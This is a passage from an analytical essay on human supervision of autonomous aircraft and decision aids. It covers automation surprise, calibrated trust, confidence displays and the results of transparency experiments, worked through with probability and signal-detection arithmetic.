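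These findings draw on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, which makes them a firmer basis for the third premise than three accident stories. However, Woods and Sarter say that most of the surprises had no significant consequences, and give much of the credit to the crews' expertise in working around the automation.

### When surprise is no longer a sign of error

Airline pilots who see their autopilot do something unexpected can infer that something is wrong, either with the machine or with their own understanding of it. A test pilot of uncrewed combat aircraft, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, thinks supervisors of the new aircraft are losing this clue. Older uncrewed aircraft follow a fixed set of approved actions when they lose contact with their pilot, and crews treat any departure from those actions as a malfunction. The new software can find solutions that nobody programmed,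 so its behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected".

The pilot describes a jet patrolling a set area when one corner becomes unavailable. A person would barely adjust the route. The software might stop following the boundary and cut across the corner to cover more ground. On a map, this could look the same as misreading the boundary.

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose that 5% of a jet's manoeuvres are errors, and that 80% of the errors surprise the pilot. If the software follows familiar rules, perhaps only 1% of its correct manoeuvres are surprising. The chance that a surprising manoeuvre is an error is then

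(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.81

If the software is inventive and 20% of its correct manoeuvres are surprising, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17

The inventive software makes no more errors than the other. But with the inventive software, a pilot who overrode every surprising manoeuvre would cancel almost five good ones for each bad one, and would miss most of the errors if he or she ignored surprises instead. The test pilot expects operators under the stress of combat to fall back on intuition and reject whatever they do not understand.

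Surprises can still be errors. When this software first flew one of the uncrewed aircraft, it had to hold an altitude and airspeed within a marked area, which required it to choose which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, and the test pilot overrode it with a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. This was a controlled test with an expert on call, and a pilot in combat would not have that support.

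As a remedy, the War on the Rocks article proposes a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, express the risk as a probability and take account of how much attention the operator can spare. For instance, software trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in an area of another shape. Before a flight, operators would compare the situations the software is likely to encounter with those it has trained on.

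In the example above, suppose that an oddly shaped area raised the error rate from 5% to 30%. The chance that a surprising manoeuvre is an error would rise from 17% to 63%. A warning in the manual to be more suspicious that day would be valuable and need no new display. However, more than a third of the surprising manoeuvres would still be correct, and the pilot could not tell from the warning which ones they were.

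### What the missing information would be

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say designers must build in observability and directability from the start. Their concept of observability covers what the automation will do next as well as what it is doing now, so it includes predictability. In their view, many systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines.

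The Defense Science Board reached a similar position from the question of why people might not trust autonomous systems. It lists six barriers:

- The machine uses different sensors and reasons differently from a person, so it may be working from different assumptions.
- It lacks awareness of itself or its surroundings, and may not recognise that it has left the conditions it was built for.
- It is hard to observe, predict, direct or audit. Auditing here means examining a permanent record of the reasons for its actions.
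- The person and the machine do not understand their common goals.
- The interface slows communication between them.
- The machine learns, so its behaviour outgrows the tests it originally passed.

The board illustrates the fourth barrier with airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew tried to continue an approach while the flight computer acted to abandon it. Clearly displaying the computer's goal would directly address that problem. Displaying a system's reasoning could likewise reveal a mistaken assumption, as when the planning agent in the previous section gave weight to an unimportant constraint.

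Transparency helps much less with the second barrier. If the software doesn't detect that it is outside the conditions it was built for, its display will show a projection that looks as reliable as any other. The pilot could detect the error only by using information the software lacks. This is a serious gap in the fourth premise, because software is especially likely to err in unfamiliar conditions.

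Bainbridge adds that if operators are to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a speed, that they can follow, even where another method would be technically better. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement begins. A display alone cannot meet this condition, and an air force that did meet it might have to give up some of the performance it wanted the software for.

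The fourth premise also requires that operators notice a difference between what the display shows for right decisions and for wrong ones. Researchers test this by varying how much of the agent's reasoning and projection participants see, then counting how often participants accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

### Limits and plays instead of insight

Even if the fourth premise is true, it means only that transparency would be enough for supervisors to tell good actions from bad ones. They need transparency only if nothing else would be enough, and there are at least two other candidates.

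One alternative to transparency is to put tight limits on what the aircraft may do. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-understood program checks the commands of a complex controller and changes any that would break a safety rule. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the checking program needs only its output and the state of the aircraft.

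In the best-known example, the complex controller is a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in the F-16 fighter takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It has no access to the pilot's reasons for diving. Hobbs and Li report that by 2023 it had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since entering service in 2014. This is strong evidence that a supervisor can catch a particular kind of error without knowing the reasoning behind it.

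But the system works because designers could define the error in advance. Almost any flight path that is about to meet the ground is wrong, whatever the pilot intended. Few of an uncrewed jet's possible mistakes are so easy to define. The jet could obey every limit on height, distance and fuel while searching the wrong valley or leaving the fighter it was supposed to protect. No simple rule can identify these mistakes, because whether an action is good depends on the purpose of the mission.

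The other candidate is a set of "plays". As in American football, a play is a named plan that everyone has learned beforehand. A fighter pilot might call a play in which the autonomous jet flies ahead, searches a sector from west to east at a set height, and returns. The pilot knows the jet's intention from calling the play, and roughly what it should do next from practising it. A departure from the pattern becomes suspicious again, as in the first calculation above, where 81% of surprises were errors.

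Plays are attractive for a busy pilot because most of the learning takes place on the ground. They also make the system more predictable, which Endsley counts as part of transparency, without adding anything to the display. But a play strict enough to make every surprise suspicious would rule out solutions that the operator did not anticipate. The War on the Rocks article argues for these aircraft because they can find such solutions, and warns that without them the Air Force will end up with "just another drone".

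A looser play, such as "protect my left side", keeps the flexibility but leaves the pilot unsure whether a sudden turn away is a mistake or a clever response to a threat. Even with a strict play, the pilot has to know whether the plan still suits the situation. If a new radar appears in the sector, a jet that continues its search as rehearsed will not surprise the pilot but may be making a serious error.

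Limits and plays can therefore replace some transparency. For well-defined hazards, a limit is probably the better choice because it doesn't depend on the pilot's attention. The supervisor needs insight only into the decisions that limits and plays leave open. If a jet only flies rehearsed patterns, a clear display of its current step and surroundings might be enough. A jet that interprets broad directives leaves much more for the supervisor to judge.

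### Time and authority to act

The final premise assumes that the supervisor can act on the information. Two jets flying head-on, each at six nautical miles a minute, get one nautical mile closer every five seconds. If a display first shows the conflict when they are four miles apart, the supervisor has 20 seconds to notice it, understand it, choose a response and send a command.

People can need longer than that even to recognise a problem with the pilot beside them. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The first officers took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice and correct the situation, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Recognising a silent colleague is a different task from reading a display, so the times may not apply to displays. But the first officers were also very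 reluctant to take control, although they had a full set of controls and good reason to use them.

Bainbridge accepts that some failures happen too fast for people to handle. An operator may have time to work out what is wrong if the process can be left for several minutes, but a process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. *Autonomous Horizons* likewise allows automation to take over from the airman in limited cases, such as when there is very little time.

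Information also takes effort to use. Bainbridge reports a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Woods and Sarter observe that operators have to monitor and communicate more as a situation becomes more troubled and moves faster, so an interface that takes work to use does the most harm when operators are busiest. Pilots are therefore likely to have the least time to read a display of the aircraft's reasoning in the situations where they most need it.

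A supervisor may also see the problem in time but be unable to correct it. Woods and Sarter warn that people who can see a machine's reasoning but cannot direct it may be able to say what is wrong with its solution, yet can fix it only by taking over completely. That is a poor option for a fighter pilot, who is already flying another aircraft. Being able to change a single constraint, such as the edge of the search area, would be much more useful.

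Critics can fairly say that transparency without the time or authority to act merely shifts blame. Suppose a display showed the jet's mistaken assumption for three seconds before a collision. Investigators could later establish that the pilot had the information, and the manufacturer could say its interface worked. Woods and Sarter describe how reviewers with hindsight ask how a crew could have missed the critical item. They also quote a joking definition of an interface as an arbitrary line drawn to "apportion the blame for malfunctions".

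This objection is sound, but it is an objection to making the pilot responsible. If nobody could have acted in three seconds, the organisation that fields the aircraft should provide an automatic safeguard, restrict where the aircraft flies or accept the risk openly. More information would not give the pilot a real chance to intervene. The legal duties of operators and commanders are a separate matter, but War on the Rocks also calls for guidance that spells out how far an operator is responsible for the software's behaviour as conditions change.

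A pilot with a minute to spare, a clear display, a working command link and the authority to reject a recommendation may still glance at it and approve it, particularly if the last hundred were right. Experiments on over-reliance examine how often people do this. Designers have long tried to force operators to pay attention, for example by making them keep a written log of a steady process, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

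## Calibrated trust

A pilot who approves a recommendation after a glance is acting on trust. That is not always a mistake, because nobody can check everything an autonomous aircraft does. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust replaces supervision where people cannot observe directly, and guides their choices when a machine is too complex to understand fully.

Trust does harm when it doesn't match the machine's capabilities. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

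### Trust, reliance and compliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other researchers have defined it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See reconcile these definitions using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, one can change without the other.

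Pilots' behavior can be a misleading measure of how much they trust an uncrewed jet. One pilot may trust the jet but keep checking it because squadron rules require it, while another may distrust it but leave it alone because a missile warning takes up all the pilot's attention. An observer who counted glances and interventions would wrongly conclude that the second pilot trusted the jet more. Pilots who trust the jet's navigation may also override it if they are more confident in their own.

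Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance from reliance. As Chen and colleagues explain his terms, compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions when none does. Reliance in the usual sense covers both.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 one-minute periods of flight contain a real conflict with other traffic, and that an alert sounds in all 10 and in 90 others. No conflict then occurs without an alert, but only one alert in ten signals a real conflict. The pilot should therefore rely completely on the absence of an alert, and treat an alert as a reason to look for traffic rather than as proof of a conflict.

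If engineers make the alert less sensitive, so that it sounds in 8 of the 10 real conflicts and 8 other periods, an alarm is right half the time, and the pilot has more reason to comply when it sounds. But 2 of the 984 silent periods now contain a conflict, so the pilot has less reason to rely on the alert when it is silent. A single answer to "How much do you trust the alert?" could not express both changes.

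Chen and colleagues adapt the terms to agents that give advice, measuring reliance by how many sources the operator consults and compliance by whether the operator follows the agent's plan. An operator who consults only the agent but usually rejects its plans has high reliance and low compliance. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check which meanings each study uses.

### How trust can fit the automation

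Lee and See describe the fit between trust and automation in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust matches the automation's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes with capability, so an operator with poor resolution trusts a good system only slightly more than a bad one. Specificity is how far trust depends on the particular function or time. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust a jet to navigate but not to identify targets. A pilot with high temporal specificity would trust it less while its radar was malfunctioning.

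An operator's trust in an aid can match the aid's average accuracy and still lead the operator to follow it when they shouldn't. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% in cloud, the two conditions occur equally often, and the operator alone is right 75% of the time in both. On average the aid is right 77.5% of the time. An operator who expects it to be right about 78% of the time in both conditions is well calibrated overall, but will always follow it because 78% is better than 75%, even in cloud, where the operator alone is more accurate.

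| Use of the aid | Correct in clear air | Correct in cloud | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Only in clear air | 95% | 75% | 85% |

Always following the aid is barely better than not having it. An operator who follows it only in clear air gains another 7.5 percentage points without any improvement in the aid. This gain depends on how often the aid performs badly, and would shrink to 1.5 points if only 10% of cases were in cloud.

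Uniform trust can also lead to disuse. If an operator who is right 80% of the time alone expected the aid to be right 78% of the time in all conditions, the operator would ignore it even in clear air. The operator would then make 80% of decisions correctly, but using the aid only in clear air would raise this to 87.5%.

Operators whose trust matches the aid's accuracy can still make poor decisions about when to follow it if they misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose the original operator knew how accurate the aid was in both conditions but believed their own accuracy was only 55%. Following the aid in cloud would still seem sensible, and the result would again be 77.5%. No display about the aid alone would correct this mistake.

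Even the operator who scores 85% accepts every error the aid makes in clear air. If the aid and the operator made errors independently, and the operator always chose the right answer when either of them had it, the operator would be correct in 1 − (0.05 × 0.25) ≈ 99% of cases in clear air and 1 − (0.40 × 0.25) = 90% in cloud, or about 94% overall. Information about individual cases could therefore add at most about 9 percentage points, and less in practice because nobody could choose perfectly.

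People can adjust their trust to a system's reliability without being told what it is. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants watched videos of an automated driving system that was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. They always trusted it more at 95% than at the lower levels, but the difference between 80% and 70% was less clear. In one comparison, average trust ratings fell to 4.45 with the 80% system and 4.33 with the 70% system, although the 70% system made 50% more errors. This looks like poor resolution, but ten videos may be too few to reveal the difference.

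### Measuring trust

Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants did a memory task with advice from an image-recognition aid. After receiving the advice, they marked their trust on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100. At the end, participants filled in two longer questionnaires adapted from well-known ones.

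Scores on such a line can show whether trust rises and falls with the aid's reliability, but not whether trust is at the right level, because a score of 70 does not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 70% of the time. To check the level, researchers can ask people to estimate the aid's accuracy and compare the estimate with its actual accuracy.

Behavioural measures include how much advice people accept, how often they check it, and their hit and correct rejection rates. These come closer to what matters in flight, but they also reflect workload, time pressure and self-confidence. Researchers need to separate these influences from trust to build automation that adjusts its display to an estimate of the operator's trust.

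People's trust ratings often don't match their behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about how an expert system worked. The information helped to calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. This makes more sense if people compare the system with their own judgement, as in the cloud example, than if they consider only its reliability. A better estimate of the system's reliability would then change their decision only if it changed whether they thought the system was more accurate than they were.

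Questionnaires about a person's general attitude to automation can be even more misleading. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

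Experience also changes behaviour, which matters because many experiments use students. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how autonomous systems can influence trust, describes experiments in which Victor Riley compared 30 students with 34 professional pilots. In one, participants sorted characters while doing a second task, and could use an automated aid whose reliability varied. The pilots used the automation more, but responded to changes in its reliability much as the students did. Sorting characters is very different from flying, but the results suggest that student experiments may underestimate how much pilots rely on automation while still showing correctly how changes in reliability affect them.

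### Confidence that changes from case to case

Operators can vary their trust only if they can tell when the automation is likely to be wrong. They can see some causes of error, such as cloud, but many others are not visible. One solution is for the system to display its confidence, an estimate of the chance that its current advice is right.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with pilots. Their aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Ice on the tail can require almost the opposite response to ice on the wings, so a pilot who follows the wrong advice may cause a stall, in which the wing or tail stops producing enough lift.

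Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit, for a total of 840 approaches. One group knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The other had a continually updated display of the system's current confidence and its recent trend.

The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. A pilot who knows that the advice was doubtful can more readily suspect it was wrong when the aircraft fails to recover, and try the other response sooner.

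The experiment provides good evidence for showing uncertainty, since it tested professional pilots who had to act under pressure. It provides little evidence about showing the automation's reasoning, which the display did not do. It also could not show whether the display took attention away from other tasks, because all the pilots missed the equipment failure they were supposed to watch for, with or without the updated display.

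The benefit also depends on the confidence estimates being accurate, and they might not be for a kind of icing absent from the neural network's training data. Pilots who had learned to follow the aid when its confidence was high would then be worse off than pilots who knew only that the aid was wrong 30% of the time.

A medical experiment suggests that displaying an AI's confidence can also slow decisions. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that when the AI showed low confidence, users trusted its advice about breast cancer less, agreed with it less, and took longer to reach a diagnosis. High confidence raised trust only slightly. Taking longer over doubtful advice is sensible in a clinic, but a pilot with 20 seconds to avoid a collision may not have time and would need a safe default, such as turning away, for when confidence is low.

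### Trust as predicting failure

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) presents the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, which defines trust as people's confidence that they can predict when the automation will fail. An operator forms an expectation, compares it with what happens, and gains or loses confidence accordingly. On this account, operators' trust in a very reliable system is fragile if they cannot predict its rare failures, but they can have sound trust in a much less reliable system whose failures are easy to foresee.

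To test this, Carter and colleagues had 98 students identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, and analysed the results of 93. An aid called SAM gave each ship's type and heading, and the student accepted the advice or entered a different answer. SAM's advice was correct for half of the 96 ships: all of those in clear conditions, half of those in haze and none of those in fog. The students knew it was less reliable in haze and fog, but not by how much.

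One group of students heard SAM speak in a monotone, and another heard its voice rise and fall at random. For a third group, SAM's voice rose, as in a question, when SAM was wrong about the type or heading, and fell when it was right. Sensitivity (d′) averaged 4.54 in the third group, compared with 2.06 with the monotone and 2.16 with the random inflections. For someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, a d′ of 4.54 corresponds to accepting about 99% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice, and a d′ of 2.06 to accepting about 85% and 15%.

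A simple strategy comes close to the lower figure. A student who always accepted advice in clear conditions, never accepted it in fog and accepted it at random half the time in haze would accept 40 of the 48 correct answers and 8 of the 48 wrong ones, giving a d′ of about 1.93. The students could also look at the ships, so they may not have used this strategy, but knowing the conditions in which the aid fails clearly helps a great deal even without a confidence display.

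The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because the informative voice's tone was always accurate and the students only had to reject the answers given in a rising tone. No real aircraft could offer such a signal, since software that could always detect its own errors could correct them or at least stay silent. The experiment shows that people readily use a perfect signal of uncertainty, but not how they would use one that was right 80% of the time.

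Carter and colleagues also gave the students a trust questionnaire and compared the answers with d′. The correlation was 0.36 overall, so the ratings accounted for about 13% of the variation in sensitivity. It was 0.57 in the group with the informative voice and practically zero in the group with random inflections. The correlations were not higher partly because a student who distrusted SAM, and so examined each ship carefully, could have a very high d′.

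### Whether higher trust ratings count as success

Chen and colleagues want trust to match the system's reliability, even if that means lowering trust. They therefore don't consider a more transparent display a success just because it raises trust ratings.

Suppose an aid is right 60% of the time and users of an ordinary display estimate its accuracy at 50%. If a transparent display raises their estimate to 70%, they trust the aid more, but their estimate is still off by 10 percentage points. They are also more likely to accept bad advice. A study that tests only one level of reliability and reports only trust ratings cannot distinguish this from an improvement.

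In the periscope experiment, students who heard the informative voice gave SAM an average trust rating of 5.39, against 4.55 for those who heard the monotone, although its advice was equally unreliable for both groups. The first group had good reason to trust SAM more, even while rejecting about half of its recommendations, because the voice let them tell when to ignore its advice and so made the system as a whole much more useful. Yet their higher trust looks like overtrust on a strict reading of Chen and colleagues.

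The apparent conflict comes from using one rating to measure two different things. Operators should trust an individual recommendation according to how likely it is to be right, and the whole system according to how much it helps them, which includes how clearly it reveals its weak points. Higher trust ratings therefore count as success only if researchers also find that trust follows reliability more closely or that operators make better decisions, or if independent evidence already shows that people trust a good system too little.

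### Trust built on record and purpose

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulls F-16s out of dives towards the ground, but pilots can switch it off, so it can save only those who trust it enough to leave it on. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, pilots initially did not like a system that takes full control of their aircraft.

The engineers' design principles, in order of priority, were that the system must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, not get in the way of the mission, and avoid collisions. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers applied the second principle. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up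 earlier or later than they meant to. The developers used these flights to work out how late the system had to act to avoid being a nuisance to pilots. They measured this limit in seconds before impact, whereas earlier designs had used height above the ground.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about the result. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and secondly because they had seen it work reliably in testing. They also liked the two chevrons on the head-up display, which move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will take over. The manoeuvre was familiar because pilots learn to recover in the same way.

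These reasons fit Lee and See's three bases of trust. The absence of false alarms and the successful tests concern performance, or what the automation does. The chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre help pilots understand its process, or how it works. The system's purpose, or why it exists, is unusually clear because every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground.

Lee and See argue that trust with several bases is more stable than trust with one, and that trust based on understanding an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based on its reliability alone. The second claim comes from research on close relationships between people, and a machine has no motives beyond its designers' intentions. Still, a pilot who relies only on a system's good record has no way to interpret its first failure, while one who knows what the system is for and how it works may be able to trace the failure to a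 particular condition and keep trusting the system under other conditions.

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that Auto-GCAS received credit for saving its first F-16 over Syria. Lee and See note that such second-hand information can also shape trust before someone has used a system. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) extended the research beyond test pilots, interviewing Air Force F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study.

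The test-pilot interviews explain why people trusted the system, but not whether they trusted it the right amount. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system always to save them might fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help them do this by showing how close they are to the limit. The developers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before, but those accidents involved pilots who were not counting on a rescue. If pilots began to dive lower because of the system, they would get into situations that the 98% figure does not cover, and their trust could become excessive even if the system itself did not change.

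Trust in an uncrewed jet that interprets broad directives will be harder to build in this way. The collision avoidance system has one job and one manoeuvre, so each success is evidence of how it will perform next time. A pilot who has watched a jet complete 200 searches has learned much less about how it will behave as an escort.

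## Experiments on whether transparency improves decisions

Researchers test whether transparency improves decisions by giving people an aid that errs in a known share of cases and varying how much of its reasoning the screen shows. People generally make better decisions when the screen shows more of the reasoning. In the task with the most detailed results, however, they improve by accepting more good advice, and they still accept about as much bad advice as they do with the less detailed display.

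### Choosing between two plans

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a typical version of the task. The screen shows an aerial map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, and a student has up to 25 seconds to decide which one to send. The better choice depends on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use, and each mission weights these factors differently. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its path.

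An aid called the Recommender analyzes the same information. It labels its recommended vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B, so the student accepts the advice by choosing Plan A.

Suppose that arrival time has 80% of the weight. An aircraft would take 12 minutes and a ground vehicle 14, but rain on the aircraft's path increases its time to 16 minutes, so the ground vehicle is better. If the Recommender does not account for the rain, it will wrongly propose the aircraft.

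With low transparency, the student sees only how heavily the aid weights each factor. To catch the mistake, the student has to notice the rain, work out both arrival times and find that the answer differs from the advice. With high transparency, bar graphs also show the aid's score for each vehicle on each factor, the conditions it took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each condition. The aircraft's bar would stand at 12 with no rain symbol above it, so a student who compared the graph with the map could see the mistake without working out the arrival times.

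The Recommender can also include a condition but give it the wrong value. In 10% of the missions where its advice is right, it makes an error too small to change the answer. This stops students from choosing Plan B whenever they find an error in the graph.

The low-transparency display roughly matches level 1 of the SAT model, and the high-transparency display matches all three levels. Comparing them therefore cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the projected outcomes.

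The task is also a simple form of in-the-loop control, because there are only two plans and rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. A pilot who rejected an uncrewed jet's plan would still have to find a better one.

### Two experiments on base defence

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, a software agent offered a top recommendation and a second plan. The students completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first level showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its projections and their uncertainty.

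The top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of external information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. The students' performance, trust in the agent and ratings of its usability all increased with transparency, but their workload and response times did not. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the students were best at following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display.

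This is encouraging because supervisors are most useful when they have information the software lacks. But each student saw only three wrong recommendations at each level, so their correct rejection rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The finding is based on averages of these coarse scores.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar experiment, also on base defence. With more transparency, participants again performed better and had better-calibrated trust, without reporting a significantly higher workload. This time, though, they responded more slowly, which the researchers attribute to the extra time needed to process the information.

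The layout may also have contributed. Mercado and colleagues used text, changes to the vehicle symbols on the map and a pie chart. Stowers and colleagues moved most of the information to an area below the map, where participants read text and sliding scales. Because both the layout and the conditions changed, the two experiments don't show whether transparency generally slows people down.

Accounts of what the least transparent display showed also differ. Stowers and colleagues say that it gave only basic information, such as vehicle locations and proposed routes. The 2018 article, which shares some of their authors, says that it already included the agent's reasoning and that the other displays added projections and then uncertainty. The experiment tests the value of reasoning and uncertainty if the first account is right, but if the second is right, every participant saw the agent's reasoning,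 so the benefit must have come from the projections and uncertainty.

The value of showing uncertainty is less clear. An earlier report, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017), found that transparency improved performance but warned that displaying uncertainty might lower trust and usability. Bhaskara notes that Mercado and colleagues found the opposite for usability. A loss of usability is harder to justify than a loss of trust, which might be appropriate.

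### A detailed test with 131 students

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues used many more missions. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, and the order varied between students. The Recommender was right in 75% of missions. For 67 of the students, its advice also came with a confidence level.

Among the 64 students who did not receive confidence information, high transparency raised the hit rate from .85 to .91. The correct rejection rate was .72 with low transparency and .73 with high. (One summary in the article swaps the two overall hit rates, but the detailed results and statistical tests both show that the rate rose.) The table shows these rates as numbers of decisions.

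| Decisions per 100 missions | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (of 75) | 64 | 68 |
| Right plans rejected | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong plans rejected (of 25) | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong plans accepted | 7 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 86 or 87 |

Accepting every recommendation would have produced 75 correct decisions. The students made about 7 more than that with low transparency and 11 or 12 more with high transparency. Almost all of the improvement from low to high transparency came from rejecting fewer good plans.

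The students had also completed 20 practice missions without the Recommender, in which this group chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. The low-transparency aid therefore seems to have made them faster, at 11.9 seconds per correct decision instead of 14.0, but no more accurate. When its advice was wrong, they were right only 72% of the time. This suggests that bad advice misled them, although the missions in which the aid failed may have been harder. The comparison with the practice missions is also rough, because those came first.

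The experiment could have missed a small gain in correct rejections, but probably not a large one. Across all 131 students, the rate was .72 with low transparency and .73 with high. Even if each student's two rates were unrelated, the spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −4 to +6 percentage points. With a gain of 6 points, students would catch one or two more wrong plans in every 25.

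The students became better at telling right advice from wrong, with sensitivity (d′) rising from 1.79 to 2.18. They also became more inclined to agree, with bias (c) moving from −0.23 to −0.40. The correct rejection rate stayed flat, but if readier agreement alone had raised the hit rate from .85 to .91, it would have fallen from .72 to about .61 on the signal detection formulas given earlier, and the students would have accepted nearly 10 of the 25 wrong plans.

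Some lean towards agreement makes sense with an aid that is right three times as often as it is wrong. If accepting wrong advice is k times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the best bias in the standard signal detection model is

c = ln(k / 3) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 2.18 and equally harmful mistakes, the best value is about −0.50. The students' −0.40 was therefore slightly cautious, and the shift towards agreement was not by itself a sign of over-reliance.

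The best bias changes when wrong advice is dangerous. If k is 3, the operator should have no bias toward accepting or rejecting plans. If k is 10, the best bias is about +0.55, toward rejecting. An operator with that bias and the same sensitivity would accept only about 1 of the 25 wrong plans but would reject 22 of the 75 right ones. Transparency that improves sensitivity makes this trade-off less severe, but operators benefit fully only if they also adjust their bias to the stakes.

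High transparency also improved the other measures. When students had no confidence information, high transparency reduced the time they took to make correct decisions from 11.9 seconds to 10.7, and their average workload rating from 4.56 to 4.31 on a ten-point scale. Trust rose from 2.29 to 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, still below the midpoint. Across the whole experiment, students also rated the more transparent aid as more usable.

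### Adding a statement of confidence

The other 67 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. Of every 100 recommendations, 50 were labelled highly confident, of which 5 were wrong, and 50 were labelled somewhat confident, of which 20 were wrong.

| Measure | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
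|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .87 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .74 | .64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The students used the labels, agreeing more readily and deciding faster when the Recommender's confidence was high, but they were no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. Overall, they did no better than the students who saw no labels. Averaged over both levels of transparency, the two groups made about 85 and 84 correct decisions per 100 missions.

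On highly confident advice, the students made about 44 correct decisions out of 50. Accepting all of it would have given them 45, but they would have accepted all five errors instead of about two. Their scrutiny helped much more on somewhat confident advice, where they made about 41 correct decisions out of 50, compared with only 30 if they had accepted everything.

The labels could not have helped much in this task. If students had a d′ of 1.85 throughout and always chose the bias that gave the most correct decisions, knowing the confidence level would have added fewer than two correct decisions per 100. The lack of a measurable benefit is therefore weak evidence against confidence displays in general.

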